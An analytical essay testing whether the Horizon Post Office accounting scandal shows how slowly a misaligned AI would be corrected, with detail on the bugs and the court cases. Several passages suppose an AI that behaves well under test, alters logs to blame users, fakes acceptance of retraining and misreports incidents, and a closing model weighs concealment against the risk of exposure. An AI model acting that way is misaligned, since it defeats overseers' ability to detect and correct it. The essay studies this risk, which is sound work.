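# Whether software scandals such as Horizon set a lower bound on how hard misaligned AI would be to correct

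## The argument and the terms it uses

Faulty software sometimes stays in service for years after it first does harm. Several writers have treated such cases as a warning about artificial intelligence. One argument based on these cases is that people took a very long time to correct a program that had no aims of its own and did nothing to protect its errors, while an AI system with aims its makers never intended might hide what it had done, argue that it was right, or tamper with the records that would show otherwise. On this argument, people should expect to need at least as long to correct such an AI, and probably longer.

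According to the computing magazine Communications of the ACM, the UK Post Office introduced Horizon, an accounting system from Fujitsu, in its branches in 1999. The software's errors created false shortfalls, and the Post Office held its subpostmasters, the self-employed people who run the branches, liable for them. The magazine reports that nearly 1,000 people suffered lasting financial harm. In a civil case that the High Court decided in 2019, the subpostmasters' expert listed 29 bugs, of which the Post Office eventually accepted 21.

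Philosophers call this kind of reasoning an a fortiori argument, in which what holds in an easier case holds all the more in a harder one. If a removal firm needs four people to carry an upright piano, it will need at least four for a concert grand. Here, Horizon is the easier case and misaligned AI is the harder one. The conclusion is a lower bound, a value that the true quantity cannot fall below. Unlike the claim that misaligned AI would often take longer to correct than Horizon, it allows no exceptions, so a single misaligned AI that people caught and fixed within a week would count against it.

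### Faults and the time it takes to correct them

A misaligned AI is an AI system that pursues aims its developers or users did not intend. Many authors use the term for something more alarming. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, apply it to goals that conflict with human interests, and Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, worries about systems whose objectives would give them reasons to seek power over people. The broader sense is more useful for a comparison with ordinary software. It includes a customer-service model that has learned to end conversations quickly when the company wanted it to solve problems, even if the model does nothing to preserve that behaviour.

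A passive fault is a defect that does nothing to prevent its own discovery or repair, such as a rounding error in a payroll program. An adversarial fault is a defect whose source acts to prevent discovery or repair and adapts to what investigators do. For example, a clerk who steals from the same payroll switches to small payments when auditors start to sample large ones. An employer may defend a passive fault by insisting that the payroll program is right, but the program itself does nothing to help.

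Correction time is the time from a fault's first harm until someone repairs the fault or withdraws the system. It has four stages: people notice that something is wrong, they attribute it to the system, those with the power to act acknowledge the fault, and someone repairs it.

- Noticing: in March the household sees that its bill has doubled.
- Attribution: in April someone switches off everything at the fuse box and watches the meter go on counting. Until then the old freezer was the likelier culprit.
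- Acknowledgement: in June the supplier, after two months of replying that customers underestimate their use, accepts that the meter is wrong.
- Repair: in July an engineer fits a new one.

The four delays add up to a correction time of six months. The largest causes were a slow bill and a stubborn supplier, while the meter was easy to test. We therefore can't tell much from a long correction time about how well a fault was hidden until we know which stage took up the time. An AI could lengthen the total by delaying just one stage, and a better tool for the people at one stage could shorten it.

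### Two devils and two computers

The idea that a fault which resists correction calls for different methods is older than the field of AI safety. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), set it out in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950, revised 1954). He wrote that scientists play a game against disorder, and asked which of two devils they are playing. He named the devils after two theological views of evil. Manichaeans held that evil was a power at war with good, while Augustine came to think of it as the absence of good. Wiener's Manichaean devil will use any trick to win. He keeps his policy of confusion secret and changes it if people show signs of working it out. The Augustinian devil is only a measure of human weakness. People may need all their resources to uncover him, but once they have, he does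 not change his ways just to confuse them again.

Wiener compared the Manichaean devil to a poker player. Drawing on the mathematician John von Neumann, he explained that a player bluffs both to win the occasional hand and to stop opponents from profiting by the certainty that he never bluffs. For an investigator, facing an opponent who sometimes bluffs is worse than being told a single lie, because it makes the opponent's honest answers less valuable too.

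Wiener concluded that a physicist's results depend on his best moments, because he can repeat an experiment for years and nature does not adapt to his methods, whereas a chess player's results depend on his worst moments, because an alert opponent will punish a single mistake. He also thought that scientists' habit of assuming an honourable enemy tends to make them easy for unprincipled people to deceive in war and politics. If he was right, experience with passive faults is poor training for dealing with adversarial ones.

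Wiener's contrast concerns what happens after an investigator begins to succeed. If the fault is passive, the investigator's progress is not undone. The contrast does not rank opponents by how long they take to defeat, since the Augustinian devil may take centuries if nature is subtle enough, and a clumsy bluffer can be beaten in an evening.

The computer scientists Anderson and Needham drew the same distinction in *Programming Satan's Computer* (1995). Satan's computer is a network under an enemy's control, where a program may receive "answers which are subtly and maliciously wrong at the most inconvenient possible moment". They contrasted this with the more common problem of programming Murphy's computer, named after the law that whatever can go wrong will. Schneier (2001), in his foreword to Ross Anderson's *Security Engineering*, explained that a reliable program has to survive random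 errors, whereas a secure one has to survive an intelligent adversary who repeatedly tries to make it fail in the worst way.

Anderson and Needham's examples are cryptographic protocols, exchanges of about two to five messages by which computers prove who they are or agree on a secret key. Denning and Sacco proposed one of them in 1982. Alice wants to share a key with Bob, so she writes down the key and the time, signs the note, and encrypts it so that only Bob can read it. Bob decrypts it and now has a note signed by Alice that does not name its intended recipient. If he encrypts the same note for Charlie, Charlie will find a valid signature and mistake Bob for Alice until the timestamp expires. Including both parties' names in the note fixes the flaw. Martín Abadi first noticed it in 1994, twelve years after the protocol was proposed. A comparable flaw in a protocol that Needham himself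 had helped design went unnoticed for seventeen years.

Those two figures show how badly even experts imagine an opponent; as Anderson and Needham put it, "It is hard to simulate the behaviour of the devil". But the figures are not quite evidence about adversarial faults, because a missing name is a passive fault. Nobody spent twelve years concealing it, and the adversary is the person who might exploit it. Anderson and Needham also reported surveys of banks and utility meters in which the great majority of real security failures came from opportunists exploiting blunders in design and management. In practice, then, much of an attacker's work consists of finding mistakes that others made by accident.

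The AI case differs in two further ways. Anderson and Needham expected techniques for the hard problem to carry over to the easy one, since methods that cope with an adversary (Satan) should also help with accidental faults (Murphy). The argument from Horizon is instead that difficulty carries over from the easy problem to the hard one, so people who struggled with accidental faults will struggle more with an adversary. The adversary's location also differs. Anderson and Needham place it in the network between programs that honest people wrote, but if a misaligned AI turned adversarial, the adversary would be inside the program under inspection.

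The boundary between passive and adversarial faults is less tidy than the definitions suggest, because a passive fault can also permanently prevent its own repair. *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, an essay on superintelligent AI, describes the loss of Viking 1, a NASA lander that had worked on Mars for six years. In November 1982 engineers on Earth sent it a software update to spare its ageing battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the lander could receive no further updates, and the engineers never regained contact. The fault was still passive, like Wiener's Augustinian devil, because it blocked repair once and by accident, and could not respond to what the engineers tried next.

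### The weaker version and the stronger one

The weaker version of the argument is that the injustices AI causes will be harder to remedy than Horizon's because AI is more opaque. It is weaker in the sense that it requires no assumptions about an AI's goals.

McQuillan's *AI will create a thousand Post Office scandals* gives reasons for a similar view. He argues that better testing could have prevented Horizon's bugs, whereas AI's errors come from the same operations that make it useful. A model that recognises images can fail on inputs unlike those it learned from, and a language model produces text that is plausible but not necessarily true. There is also no certain way to establish why a system with millions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, gave a particular answer. Of the four stages, this mostly affects attribution, because an expert can identify a bug in an accounting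 program much more easily than the cause of one false sentence from a chatbot. McQuillan puts at least as much weight on the institutions that defend their systems against the people harmed, which delays acknowledgement.

Public Law Project's *How can government avoid the next Horizon scandal* gives a related warning about the UK government's growing use of AI to detect fraud and cut costs. The charity asks for openness about how systems work, an effective regulator, and legal aid for people who want to challenge a decision. These are all remedies for a system that may be opaque but does not change, or become more opaque, when people examine it.

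In the stronger version of the argument, the AI acts against its own correction, which it could do at any of the four stages. It might behave well whenever it recognised a test, so that nobody noticed a problem. It might change a log so that a user was blamed, or talk the responsible managers out of believing a complaint. It might appear to accept retraining but keep its old aims. Several of these are ways of shaping evidence, which means altering, selecting or producing the records and test results people use to judge a system. An AI model has unusual scope to do this because it writes much of what investigators read, including its chain of thought, the written reasoning a language model produces before its answer. Investigators also question the model in an alignment audit, which is meant to find out whether it has hidden aims or behaviours.

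Carlsmith describes the usual explanation for why an AI would do any of this: power is useful for a wide range of goals, so an intelligent agent with the wrong objectives would plausibly have an incentive to seek it, including over the people who might correct it. Ngo and colleagues add that if a model earns more reward in training by deceiving the people who judge its work, it could learn to deceive them, and later to appear aligned as a strategy. Both arguments are about what could happen with future systems, and neither measures how long correction would take.

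John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, comes close to the stronger version in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022). Engineers in most fields try a design, see what goes wrong and try again. Wentworth argues that AI is dangerous mainly where this loop breaks. A familiar example is a system that behaves well in order to deceive, so watching its behaviour reveals nothing. But most of his essay concerns problems that become invisible without any deceiver. He imagines an executive who pays software developers to reduce the error messages on his dashboard. The developers stop issuing the messages, the program fails silently, and customers are no better off. Wentworth thinks reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's outputs and training favours those rated well, has the same effect because it rewards errors that raters overlook. Such errors are hard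 to notice but still passive, in that they need not adapt to anyone.

Wentworth also quotes a bleaker passage by Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, in which many AI systems pursue easily measured goals and their combined efforts end up opposing large-scale attempts to fix the problem. This is active resistance, though it is spread across a whole economy and has no single culprit. Wentworth considers the objection that organisations hide problems all the time and humanity has survived. He answers that twentieth-century capabilities made it hard to wipe out the species. That answer concerns how much damage a hidden fault could do, but doesn't address how long it would stay hidden.

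Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares go further in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They distinguish the period before AI is powerful enough to kill everyone, when people can observe failures and learn from them, from the period after. On their view, a misaligned AI in the later period would leave nobody to correct it, so the worst case is a fault that is never corrected. *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* objects that the book dwells on accidents with reactors and spacecraft and passes over the ones that worked. The reviewer argues that this choice would make sense if there were a single threshold beyond which everything is lost, but that experience with AI so far does not suggest one. Arguments from Horizon raise a similar question about how the case was chosen.

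None of these writers connects the stronger version to Horizon. Wentworth does not mention it, and Yudkowsky and Soares discuss historical accidents from other kinds of engineering. The writers who start from the Post Office base their arguments on opacity and institutions. The argument that treats Horizon as the easy case and a self-defending AI as the hard one combines these two lines of thought, and it seems to have no standard published statement.

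The reply is that the abilities an AI would need to hide an error, such as reading a whole body of code or predicting where an investigator will look, could also help people find errors in ordinary software and in other AI systems. If that help outweighs the concealment, correction will take less time than it did for Horizon, when people worked without such help.

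## How Horizon's accounting errors stayed uncorrected

Some Fujitsu staff knew that Horizon could produce false figures before the Post Office began installing it in about September 1999, according to the first volume of the public inquiry's report (Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry, 2025). The High Court did not rule against the software until December 2019. Most of the twenty-year delay therefore came in the stages of correction that follow noticing a problem.

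### How a bug became a debt

Post Office branches draw up accounts every four or five weeks. Horizon takes the cash and stock that a branch held at the start of the period, adds or subtracts each transaction, and works out how much the branch should hold at the end. The subpostmaster then counts what is there. If the count is lower than Horizon's figure, the branch has a shortfall. A bug that made Horizon's figure too high could create a shortfall even when no money was missing.

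The Dalmellington bug did this by recording the same movement of cash several times. It takes its name from the branch where a subpostmaster ran into it in October 2015. Peter Fraser, the judge in the High Court case, explained the mechanism in an appendix to his ruling (Fraser (2019), in *Technical Appendix to Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"*). The bug affected "outreach" services, which the subpostmaster of a larger branch provides for a few hours a week from a van or a village hall. The subpostmaster has to move cash between the two places and record each movement on Horizon. At Dalmellington this went wrong as follows:

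1. Horizon logged the subpostmaster out automatically. The log-out script should have closed the earlier log-on script, but left it on a list of unfinished processes.
2. The subpostmaster logged back in and recorded a transfer of £8,000 to the outreach service.
3. The software checked the list to see whether the transfer was complete. Because the old script was still there, it kept the delivery screen open with the Enter key working.
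4. The subpostmaster pressed Enter three more times, and each press recorded the £8,000 again.

The records now showed a movement of £32,000, although only £8,000 in cash had moved. Anyone who counted the money would find £24,000 missing.

The Callendar Square bug, also named after a branch, affected transfers within a single post office. A branch can divide its cash and stock into several "stock units", such as one for each clerk's till. In the first version of Horizon, a branch's computers synchronized their records by copying messages to one another using Escher's Riposte program. Sometimes Riposte failed to release a lock on the data, and the copying stopped.

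Suppose a clerk moves £1,000 from one till to another and accepts the transfer at one counter, but the message recording this hasn't reached a second counter. The transfer still appears to be waiting there, so someone accepts it again. Horizon has now added £2,000 to its figure for the receiving till, although the drawer has gained only £1,000. At the end of the period, the branch's accounts show a £1,000 shortfall.

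### Engineers noticed early

Subpostmasters began to complain almost as soon as they had Horizon, according to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry. Fujitsu's support staff kept a ticket for each incident and a Known Error Log, which described recurring problems and what to do about them. The experts in the High Court case used these records to date many of the faults. Of the 29 entries in Fraser's *Summary of Bugs, Errors, Defects* (2019), eight go back to 1999, 2000 or 2001. One of these is a group of faults that engineers introduced while fixing others. Fraser found that five of the 29 had no effect on branch accounts.

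Callendar Square was one of the early bugs. In February 2006 Anne Chambers, who worked for Fujitsu, wrote in an email that the Riposte problem "has been around for years and affects a number of sites most weeks", and that Escher had finally done something about it. The Post Office told the court that the bug's effects ended in 2006, but Fraser concluded that they lasted until 2010, when a new version of Horizon stopped using Riposte. As far as he could tell, nobody had told any subpostmasters about the problem.

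Engineers fixed some other bugs much faster. The table gives Fraser's findings on four of them and the date the Post Office first accepted each one in the litigation.

| Bug | Years of effect | What engineers did | Post Office's acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Callendar Square | 2000–2010 | Knew of it for years by 2006; relied on the supplier for a fix | July 2016 |
| Receipts and payments mismatch | 2010 | Took a branch's call on 13 September; had a fix ready by mid-October | July 2016 |
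| Suspense account | 2010–2013 | Received a report on 25 February 2013; found the cause by 28 February; sent a fix to all branches in October | July 2016 |
| Dalmellington | 2010–2015 | Investigated it from October 2015; released a fix in January 2016 | During the 2019 trial |

The suspense account bug is a good example of an error that was reported but not investigated at first. The software failed to delete some temporary figures from late 2010 and reused them a year later, in the same accounting period. One branch had a false loss of £9,799.88. The two branches with the largest discrepancies told the Post Office, which wrote the amounts off but did not ask Fujitsu to investigate. When the error recurred the following year, one of the affected branches reported it to Fujitsu, and engineers found the cause in three days.

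The Dalmellington bug, by contrast, was hard to recognise. Fujitsu later counted 112 possible incidents, 65 of them between February 2010 and January 2011. It had applied fixes in April 2010 and January 2011, and incidents fell sharply after the second. But Fraser accepted that neither company knew the bug existed until late 2015. To an outsider, a delivery the software had duplicated looked the same as one a subpostmaster had entered twice by mistake. The Post Office's barrister made this point in court, but Fraser thought it helped the other side because it explained how people could mistake a software fault for human error.

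Although the Dalmellington bug lasted for years, it did not cause large losses. Staff or subpostmasters had corrected 108 of the 112 incidents at the time, and Fraser found no evidence that any subpostmaster had ended up paying for a loss the bug caused. People had been repairing its effects for five years without realising that the incidents had a common cause.

The correction time in these cases depends heavily on what counts as the fault. The receipts and payments mismatch lasted a couple of months, while the Riposte problem lasted ten years. The twenty-year figure refers to a larger fault, the Post Office's practice of treating Horizon's figures as proof of what a subpostmaster owed. Anyone who uses Horizon as a benchmark for AI needs to specify which fault they mean.

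### Why subpostmasters could not prove it

Subpostmasters could see the shortfalls in their own branches, but not Fujitsu's tickets or what was happening in thousands of other branches. To show that the software had caused a shortfall, they usually had to reconstruct a transaction from outside the system.

*What went wrong with Horizon*, a post on the computer security blog Bentham's Gaze, reproduces two examples from Fraser's judgment. In one, Mrs Burke served a customer who withdrew £150 during a national outage in May 2016, and Horizon then lost the record of the withdrawal. She tracked the customer down, found he still had his receipt, and went with him to his bank, where a cashier printed a statement confirming the withdrawal. Fraser remarked that many people would have given up on the £150.

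The other example comes from Lepton in October 2012, where the Post Office's management data showed that a subpostmaster had reversed a customer's payment of a £76.09 telephone bill. He repaid the money but denied making the reversal, and he hired a forensic accountant because he feared for his reputation. When the Fujitsu engineer Gareth Jenkins checked the more detailed audit data, he found that the subpostmaster was right. Most people would not hire an accountant over a £76 discrepancy. The case also exposed a weakness in the Post Office's usual method of investigation, because the records it normally checked attributed the reversal to the wrong person.

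Some of the Post Office's own investigations were also superficial. After a subpostmaster, Mrs Stubbs, complained about her shortfalls, the Post Office promised her MP a full investigation. The High Court's *Post Office Group Litigation* quotes the first of Fraser's two main rulings, in which he wrote that this investigation seemed to have consisted of Fujitsu asserting that there was "nothing wrong with the kit".

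Subpostmasters also could not have known that Fujitsu could alter their branch records remotely, which the Post Office publicly denied for years. Richard Roll, a former Fujitsu engineer, testified that he and his colleagues had inserted transactions at branch counters. Fujitsu's witnesses at first contradicted him, and the Post Office's computing expert wrote that he had "established" that Roll was wrong. After Roll gave a second statement, Fujitsu admitted that he was right. Bentham's Gaze notes from the judgment that an inserted transaction could look as though the subpostmaster had made it. Between 2009 and 2015, nobody could have relied on the logs to work out who had done what, because they recorded when staff with special access logged on and off but not what they did in between.

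Shortfalls became easier to attribute to Horizon when subpostmasters learned of each other's cases. In 2009 the trade magazine Computer Weekly published the stories of seven subpostmasters, as it recalls in *Post Office scandal inquiry to publish first findings this summer*. Seven similar stories from people who had never met were much harder to explain as carelessness or theft than a single shortfall was. Later that year Alan Bates, who had lost his branch, set up the Justice for Subpostmasters Alliance.

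Under pressure from MPs, the Post Office hired a firm of forensic accountants, Second Sight, to examine the cases. The firm became increasingly critical, and in 2015 the Post Office dismissed it and closed the mediation scheme meant to settle the complaints. Before the High Court trial, the Post Office also contested Second Sight's evidence. According to Post Office Scandal's *Something for the weekend*, the Post Office's barrister told the judge, Fraser, that the contents of the firm's report were "hotly in issue", but Fraser decided to hear from one of the firm's investigators.

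### What the Post Office knew and what it told the courts

By this stage the question was more whether the Post Office would admit to the faults than whether anyone had identified them. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry concluded that a number of Post Office employees, some of them senior, knew or should have known that the first version of Horizon was capable of error. Yet throughout that version's life, the inquiry found, the Post Office "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate". The inquiry went further on the 2010 successor, finding that some employees of both the Post Office and Fujitsu did know it was capable of error. Many witnesses were very reluctant to accept this.

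That fiction mattered most in the criminal courts. The Post Office brought its own prosecutions in England and Wales between 2000 and autumn 2013, and used Horizon's data as evidence that money was missing. Other authorities prosecuted subpostmasters in Scotland and Northern Ireland. Prosecutors told the courts, directly or by implication, that the data was wholly reliable.

A rule of evidence made Horizon's records hard to challenge in court. Until April 2000, when the Post Office was still installing Horizon, prosecutors in England and Wales who relied on a computer's records had to show that the computer had been working properly. The Youth Justice and Criminal Evidence Act 1999 removed that requirement, and courts then presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence that it was not.

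A defendant who wanted to rebut the presumption therefore needed evidence of a fault. The best evidence was in Fujitsu's tickets and error log, which defendants depended on the prosecution to disclose. If the prosecution failed to do so, the court had no reason to doubt the computer's figures, which then served as evidence that the defendant had taken the money. The fuller audit data could have helped, but it had to be requested from Fujitsu, and *Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"* (Fraser, 2019) notes a dispute about whether Fujitsu's retrieval charges had discouraged the Post Office from making requests.

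Evidence at the public inquiry suggests that some of the non-disclosure was deliberate. Computer Weekly reports that the inquiry heard that lawyers hid material that would have made prosecutions unsafe, and that witnesses changed their statements at the Post Office's prompting. The inquiry has yet to publish its conclusions on this. Whether Horizon still counts as a purely passive case depends on how one treats the conduct of the people who acted in its defence.

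Reform of the legal presumption that computers work correctly has been slow. After the 2019 trial, a post on the blog Bentham's Gaze called for lawmakers to revisit it. The presumption was still in force in January 2025, when the Ministry of Justice opened a call for evidence on it. Replacing it is difficult. A commenter on the blog post who had worked as an expert witness pointed out that most systems are built with serious deficiencies and that even the best fail occasionally. A rule that excluded records from any imperfect computer would therefore exclude nearly all computer records. A narrower rule could require the party relying on a computer to hand over its error logs, which would have greatly helped the subpostmasters.

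### The argument about robustness

The subpostmasters took the dispute to the civil courts in 2016, and the High Court approved a group action in March 2017. There were about 555 claimants. In its formal reply of July 2016, the Post Office acknowledged three bugs but still argued that Horizon was robust and extremely unlikely to have caused the shortfalls. It blamed the shortfalls on the claimants' carelessness, other failings or crimes, and counterclaimed for damages for fraud.

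The argument that Horizon was robust was a reasonable one. Horizon handled about six million transactions a day. Double-entry bookkeeping, which records every transaction in two places that must agree, reveals many mistakes as soon as someone checks the totals. When the Post Office's record of a cash delivery didn't match the branch's, Post Office staff could issue a "transaction correction" to put the accounts right. Robert Worden, the Post Office's expert, noted that they did this about 20,000 times a year. Even Jason Coyne, the claimants' expert, agreed under cross-examination that the current version of Horizon was "relatively robust".

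But a system with a low error rate per transaction can make many errors. If Horizon had mishandled only one transaction in ten million, it would still have made more than 200 errors a year. A low error rate is also weak evidence about what caused a particular unexplained shortfall. Finding the likely cause requires comparing how often bugs produce such shortfalls with how often theft and carelessness do. The Post Office argued from the rarity of bugs without accounting for the fact that subpostmasters who steal are presumably rare too.

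The experts also disagreed about what counts as harm. Worden classed a false shortfall as "transient" if someone later corrected it. The Post Office argued on this basis that bugs such as Dalmellington had done no lasting damage. Fraser rejected the distinction as a defence of Horizon, because transaction corrections happen outside the software. They depend on someone at the Post Office accepting that the figures are wrong, and if nobody does, the subpostmaster has to pay the shortfall.

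By the end of the trial, the experts disagreed less about the facts than the lawyers' arguments suggested. In a joint statement, they put the number of bugs with strong evidence of a lasting effect on branch accounts at between 12 and 29. The lower figure came from Worden, the expert for the Post Office, which had spent years describing Horizon as robust.

The Post Office put much of its effort into criticising Coyne. Its lawyers' closing submissions, published by the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2026), listed his supposed faults under a series of headings, including a lack of balance, evasive answers and a confusing position on the 29 bugs. Fraser was more critical of Worden, who seemed to him "very defensive on Fujitsu's behalf" on one of the bugs. A court needs both sides to test the experts, but here the effect was to turn a technical question that Fujitsu's engineers had partly answered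 in their own tickets into a contest between two hired experts.

### Time and money in the High Court

Litigation was also delayed for reasons that had little to do with software. In March 2019 Fraser ruled largely in favour of the subpostmasters on their contracts. The Post Office then asked him to step down for apparent bias, midway through the second trial, which concerned Horizon itself. If he had agreed, that trial would have had to restart before a new judge. He refused, and in May the Court of Appeal denied the Post Office permission to appeal. The trial should have finished by 11 April, but the experts could not begin their evidence until 4 June, as Fraser recorded. The failed application cost the Post Office more than £500,000, including the £300,000 it agreed to pay towards the other side's costs.

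A delay of even a few months, a small part of twenty years, could have ended the case, because the claimants depended on outside funding. They had run out of money by late 2019 and settled in December for about £57 million. Some £46 million of that went on litigation costs, which left less than £12 million for 555 people. The Post Office had far greater resources and might have avoided losing by prolonging the case.

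In his judgment of 16 December 2019, Fraser found that bugs, errors and defects in Horizon could cause discrepancies in branch accounts and had done so. *Denialism* (Marshall, 2020), an essay by a barrister, quotes his description of the Post Office's case as "the 21st century equivalent of maintaining that the earth is flat". *High Court critical of approach to evidence in Post Office litigation* (Green, Donnelly and colleagues, 2020), written by the claimants' barristers, stresses the importance of advancing a realistic case with carefully considered evidence.

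Even then, the criminal convictions stood. In April 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 of them and held that the Post Office's failures to investigate Horizon and disclose its problems had made the prosecutions an abuse of process. Hundreds of other people would have had to appeal individually. Parliament avoided this with the Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act 2024, which quashed all at once the convictions in England, Wales and Northern Ireland that met certain conditions. The Scottish Parliament passed a similar law.

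### Convictions, compensation and blame

Counts of the people affected vary. *Police 'focussing on 15 suspects' in Post Office Horizon scandal probe* (Rowe, LBC, November 2026) reports more than 700 convictions between 1999 and 2015 and around 1,000 wrongful prosecutions. Other reports put the number of prosecutions at more than 900. Some cases remain open. *'It beggars belief' as DWP 'drags its heels' over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (Computer Weekly, 2026) describes delays in reviewing about 100 prosecutions that the Department for Work and Pensions brought with the Post Office's support.

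Many times more people lost money than took part in the original court case. By 30 September 2026 the compensation schemes had paid about £1,731 million to more than 14,000 claimants, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*. The department had settled 87 per cent of the Horizon claims it had received. The scheme for people with convictions will close to new claims on 31 July 2027.

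The department has also announced an independent investigation of software that branches used before Horizon. A compensation scheme for one such program, Capture, has already paid out more than £9 million. Any faults in the earlier software will have taken longer to come to light than Horizon's did.

The Post Office no longer disputes that it was at fault. Its chair, Nigel Railton, apologised to every victim when the inquiry published its first volume in July 2025. In the Post Office's *We apologise unreservedly*, he said that many people had made harmful choices over two decades and that the organisation had not listened to its postmasters.

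Which individuals were to blame is a separate question, and any answer is provisional for now. The first volume of the inquiry's report dealt mainly with the effects on victims and with compensation. Paula Vennells, the former head of the Post Office, told the inquiry that she had been "too trusting" but had had no sense of a conspiracy, according to The Independent's *First Post Office inquiry report stops short of attributing blame*. Williams (2026), in *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams*, explained that five more volumes would be published together. The people and organisations he intends to criticise have a right to respond first, and he may change or remove criticisms as a result. By July 2026 he had sent warning letters for two of the volumes and was still some months from finishing. UA.News' *UK police focus on 15 suspects in Horizon case*, a second-hand account of a BBC report,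 puts publication in early 2027.

Rowe reports that by the end of November 2026 the police had interviewed 12 of their 15 suspects under caution and were still preparing files for prosecutors to consider. The police will set out a timetable only after assessing the inquiry's final report.

Horizon may still not be fully repaired. The Post Office still uses a version from 2017, which Williams began his hearings assuming was more robust than its predecessors. In the first volume of the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's report, he warned that this assumption may no longer be wholly justified, because of evidence from Fujitsu and from postmasters who currently use the system.

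## The step from passive software to a deceptive system

Several assumptions separate the history of an accounting program from any conclusion about AI. Written out in full, the argument has five premises:

1. Horizon's errors lasted D years.
2. Nothing worked against their correction.
3. A misaligned AI could conceal its errors, argue that it was right and shape the evidence, and it would do so.
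4. Adding these abilities to a fault never shortens its correction time.
5. Everything else is equal or worse for the people who oversee the AI.

The conclusion is that correcting a misaligned AI takes at least D years.

If all five premises are true, the conclusion must be true as well. Horizon took D years to correct. By the fourth premise, correction would take at least as long if the program could defend itself. By the fifth, handing that program to whoever runs the AI would not shorten the time, because conditions there are no better.

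The size of D depends on which of Horizon's faults one has in mind. If the fault is that the Post Office spent twenty years treating the software's figures as proof of debt, the comparable AI case is an organisation that treats an AI's output as proof for years. That is a much larger failure than one wrong answer from a chatbot.

People often replace this argument with a weaker claim, that correcting a misaligned AI can take as long as correcting Horizon did. The weaker claim needs far less support, because Horizon shows that a correction can take that long, whereas the argument needs every correction to take at least that long. The weaker claim may be enough for someone planning for bad cases, but it gives no reason to say that overseers could not catch a particular AI within a month.

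Even an exact repeat of Horizon might not last D years. A journalist might have published seven subpostmasters' stories together in 2004 instead of 2009, or the claimants' money might have run out before the judgment. The fifth premise therefore has to hold luck constant, along with everything else.

The third premise requires that AI systems conceal and argue. Experiments and incident reports are the evidence for whether they do. Even if they do, the other premises could still be false.

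### Horizon had human defenders

People, rather than the software itself, hid Horizon's errors. According to Communications of the ACM, when subpostmasters complained, Fujitsu and the Post Office both insisted that no one else was having problems. This was effective because other branches' troubles were the best evidence a subpostmaster could have had, and someone who believes she is the only one has no reason to look for them. The Post Office also changed its behaviour as investigators made progress, for example by dismissing Second Sight once the firm became critical.

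So people had already done for Horizon much of what, under the third premise, an AI would do for itself. Horizon's fault was passive if its source was the code, but adversarial if its source was the companies that wrote and ran the code. In the second case, both Horizon and misaligned AI would involve an adversary, and the argument would have no easy case to start from.

The technology analyst Benedict Evans gives the best-known reading of this kind in *The problem of AI ethics*. He sees an institutional failure inside Fujitsu, the Post Office and a court system that did not test the evidence properly. He writes that the failure lay in "refusing to acknowledge the bugs" rather than in the bugs themselves. Horizon used what he calls 1970s technology, yet nobody responded to the scandal by demanding a regulator for SQL, the language for querying databases. Nor did anyone propose a spreadsheet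 regulator when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX turned out to have a spreadsheet with eight different balance sheets.

Evans is arguing against a single field of AI ethics, or a single law for AI, because he thinks the problems will differ too much between, say, parole decisions and drug discovery. But his reading also changes what D measures. If he is right, twenty years is how long a determined institution could hold out against people with little money and no access to its records, and it is little evidence of how hard software errors are to find. Bentham's Gaze similarly blames prosecutors who disclosed too little, managers and ministers who supervised the Post Office poorly, and a legal system that was not sceptical enough of Horizon's evidence.

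Engineers quickly diagnosed the suspense account bug once a branch had reported it, which supports Evans. Dalmellington is the best counterexample, since it went unrecognised for more than five years without anyone having to lie. If we count only the time people spent on faults nobody was defending, D is between a few weeks and several years. The second premise is then true, but the conclusion is much less alarming.

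A good reply to Evans is that an AI could supply such a defence where no institution would. The Post Office's denials needed helpline staff, investigators, lawyers and expert witnesses, and an honest organisation would not have assembled them. But an honest organisation might let an AI answer complaints, summarise incidents and keep the logs. If the AI misreports all three, the managers may sincerely believe that nothing is wrong and tell the public so. An AI could also help an institution that was already inclined to deny problems. It could write a plausible innocent explanation for every shortfall in seconds, and no engineer would be involved who might later testify, as Richard Roll did.

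This reply saves part of the argument. If the Post Office had run a deceptive AI instead of Horizon and had behaved just as badly, correction could well have taken longer. But the reply doesn't show that a deceptive AI run by an honest organisation would take longer to correct than a passive program defended by the Post Office and its lawyers. Each case is harder in one respect and easier in another, so a fortiori reasoning can't settle which would take longer. To keep D at twenty years, the argument's supporters have to change the second premise to "nothing in the software worked against its correction", and add to the fifth that the AI's owners would be at least as obstructive as the Post Office was, which few organisations have been.

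An AI's goals may also differ from its owner's. Fujitsu's engineers knew about many of Horizon's errors, but subpostmasters and courts did not. If an AI hides its errors from its developer, the developer is also a victim, and has better access to the evidence than any subpostmaster had and a strong interest in using it.

### Concealment can give a fault away

The fourth premise is open to question because each act of concealment gives people one more thing to discover. An altered log may disagree with a backup, and a false explanation given to one manager may not fit what another heard. The premise seems obvious at first because an AI that can conceal its errors does not have to, so the ability would seem at worst useless to it.

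A simple model, with numbers invented for illustration, shows how this can shorten the time to discovery. Suppose people find a certain passive fault at a constant rate of 0.10 a year, which is roughly a one-in-ten chance each year. The average time to discovery is 1 divided by 0.10, or 10 years. Now suppose an AI conceals the fault well enough to halve that rate to 0.05. If concealment carried no risk, the average would double to 20 years.

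But say that concealment takes 100 separate acts a year, each with a 0.001 chance of exposing the AI. Together they add 100 × 0.001 = 0.10 a year to the rate of discovery. This brings the total to 0.15 a year and cuts the average time to discovery to 6.7 years, which is less than for the passive fault. If each act has only a 0.0001 chance, the acts add 0.01 a year, the total is 0.06, and the average rises to 16.7 years.

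In general, the average time to discovery is

T = 1 / (h(1 − c) + np)

where h is the yearly rate at which people would find the passive fault, c is the share of that rate which concealment removes, n is the number of acts of concealment a year and p is the chance that any one of them exposes the AI. Concealment lengthens the time only if np is smaller than ch. With the numbers above, p has to be below 0.0005, or one in 2,000.

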